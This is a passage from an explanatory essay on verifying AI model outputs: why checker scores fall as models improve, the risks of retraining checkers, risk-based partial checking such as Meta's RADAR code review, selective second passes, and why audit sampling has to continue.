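where A_own measures how well the checker separates successes from outputs that fail F, and A_cross measures how well it separates them from outputs that fail only M. A perfect checker for F has an A_own of 1. Its A_cross is ½, because it gives every output that meets F the same score. Its result is therefore 1 − q/2, which falls towards chance as the model masters F.

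In one experiment, a model had to solve GSM8K school mathematics problems and put each answer in a box. F was the box and M was the correct answer. Before training, about 84 of every 100 failed outputs had no box, and the other 16 had a wrong answer in a box. A perfect box checker wins the 84 comparisons where the box is missing and ties the other 16, so it scores about 0.92, with ties counting as half. After training, only about four of every 100 failures lacked a box, so the same checker scored about 0.52. The other experiment used propulsion engine designs that had to be feasible and meet a target mass.

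| Task | Outputs meeting F, before and after training | Perfect checker's result, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Engine design, F = feasible | 26%, 87% | 0.833, 0.515 |
| GSM8K, F = answer in a box | 42%, 98% | 0.922, 0.519 |

A developer who saw these results might conclude that the checker had stopped working, and discard it or retrain it on recent outputs. Cieślak and Łubiński tested retraining on checkers for programs that process heart recordings within a device's speed and memory limits. The original checkers scored a perfect 1.0 on a direct test of recognising violations of those limits. After retraining on new outputs labelled by overall success, they scored between 0.52 and 0.91. Using the retrained checkers to choose among 16 programs raised the share of choices that broke the limits by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

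Better labels only partly solved the problem. When the labels recorded exactly which programs broke the limits, one of the four checkers still fell to 0.77, because the new outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of outputs from the original model, which broke the limits more often, kept all four at 1.0. These were small checkers for a rule that a program can apply exactly, so the damage to a language model that judges essays could be larger or smaller.

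The remedy is to keep a stock of known failures for each requirement, test the checker on them, and include them in any retraining. Collecting them later is slow. For example, if only 4% of failed outputs lack a box, finding 100 of those means labelling about 2,500 failures. The stock also needs examples from newer models, because an older model's mistakes may be easier to catch.

If the model really has almost stopped violating a requirement, the cost rule may still justify dropping that check. But the developer should base the decision on how rare the violations are, because a fall in the checker's score doesn't show whether the checker still works. A working checker will be useful again if a later model starts making the old mistakes.

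### Between checking everything and checking nothing

If every output has the same chance of being wrong and every error costs the same, the cheapest policy is to check all of them or none, because if one check saves more than it costs, they all do. Deming therefore opposed acceptance sampling, in which a factory inspects part of each batch to decide whether to accept the whole. Baudin (2017) recounts his objection that it guarantees some customers will get defective products. A random sample is useful mainly for estimating the error rate.

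Partial checking can save money when the developer can tell which outputs are riskier. In the earlier example, 10% of tasks were unusual, with an error rate of 3%, and the rest had an error rate of 0.1%. With a perfect $2 checker and $500 errors, the average costs are:

| Policy | Cost per output |
|---|---|
| Check everything | $2.00 |
| Check nothing | $1.95 |
| Check only the unusual tasks | $0.65 |

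Meta sorts code changes in this way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes go into the codebase without human review. A statistical model estimates each change's risk of causing an incident, and most changes also need approval from an AI reviewer. If an AI agent writes a change from a preset list of instructions, those instructions need a 60-day record of no production incidents and few reverts. Meta can pause the automation if something goes wrong.

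RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into the codebase. Engineers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These comparisons don't show that human review was unnecessary, because RADAR is designed to select the safest changes. A better test would be to send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and record what they find.

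Developers could also check the outputs the model is least certain about, but this works only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a widely used language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's confident errors looked just like its confident correct answers, and its confidence scores didn't help tell them apart. Comparing several answers to the same question did help, but that means running the model several times.

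### Selective second passes

A model can also make a second pass over only some of its answers. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a small classifier to predict when a second pass would repair a wrong answer. The model, Qwen3-4B, then checked only the answers the classifier selected. "Spoiled" in the table means that the second pass changed a right answer to a wrong one.

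| Test and policy | Answers checked | Accuracy | Right answers spoiled, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, no second pass | 0% | 59.0% | 0% |
| MATH500, check everything | 100% | 75.5% | 2.2% |
| MATH500, check selectively | 48.2% | 76.3% | 1.0% |
| MATH500, longer first attempt | 0% | 76.0% | 0% |
| GSM8K, no second pass | 0% | 93.4% | 0% |
| GSM8K, check everything | 100% | 93.4% | 1.25% |
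| GSM8K, check selectively | 3.0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| GSM8K, longer first attempt | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |

Selective checking turned fewer right answers into wrong ones than checking everything did, and it was at least as accurate. But doubling the length limit on the first attempt, with no second pass, worked about as well as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens on MATH500. The model had reached the original limit before finishing its first attempt on 45% of the MATH500 problems. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise these unfinished attempts, and a version that relied on simple signs such as answer length was almost as accurate.

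The model mainly needed more room to finish, but a developer who compared only the first two rows might conclude that it needed a reviewer. A test of whether a second pass is necessary should therefore include a longer first attempt. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, checking every answer changed 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong and lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%, so dropping the second pass there would save money and improve the results.

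### Why sampling has to continue

A full check supplies the evidence that it can be dropped, and that evidence stops coming in once the check ends. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" in Deming's rule still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Papadakis analysed how the rule worked in several factories and also treats continuous monitoring as a critical assumption. In several of those factories, the process never improved enough for full inspection to stop.

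With AI systems, developers have more reason to keep sampling, because a new model version, a different prompt or a new group of users can suddenly change the error rate. An audit of the old version doesn't cover the new one, so the developer should start a new count after each update.

The smaller the sample, the more damage occurs before anyone notices a problem. If a perfect auditor examines a random 1% of outputs, an average of 100 errors will occur for each one the auditor finds. At $500 per error, that would cost $50,000. With a 5% sample, the average would be 20 errors, costing $10,000. If the auditor misses half the errors, the number of errors and their cost both double. Finding one error is a good reason to enlarge the sample or restore the full check until the developer knows more, though it doesn't prove that the error rate has risen.

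The developer can sample risky outputs more heavily, as long as it knows each output's chance of being selected. If the auditor examines 10% of routine outputs and 50% of risky ones, each audited routine output counts ten times and each audited risky one twice in the estimate of the overall error rate. The sample must still include some routine outputs, because otherwise nobody would find out if the risk classification was wrong.

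Sampling may also keep human reviewers in practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation deciding how much to invest in its staff's ability to check work. Better routine checks lower the organisation's costs, but they also reduce the benefit of building that ability. If the routine checker then fails, people catch fewer errors than they would have before the checks improved. The result is theoretical, but it suggests including some known failures in the reviewers' samples. Otherwise, reviewers of a very accurate model might go months without seeing an error.
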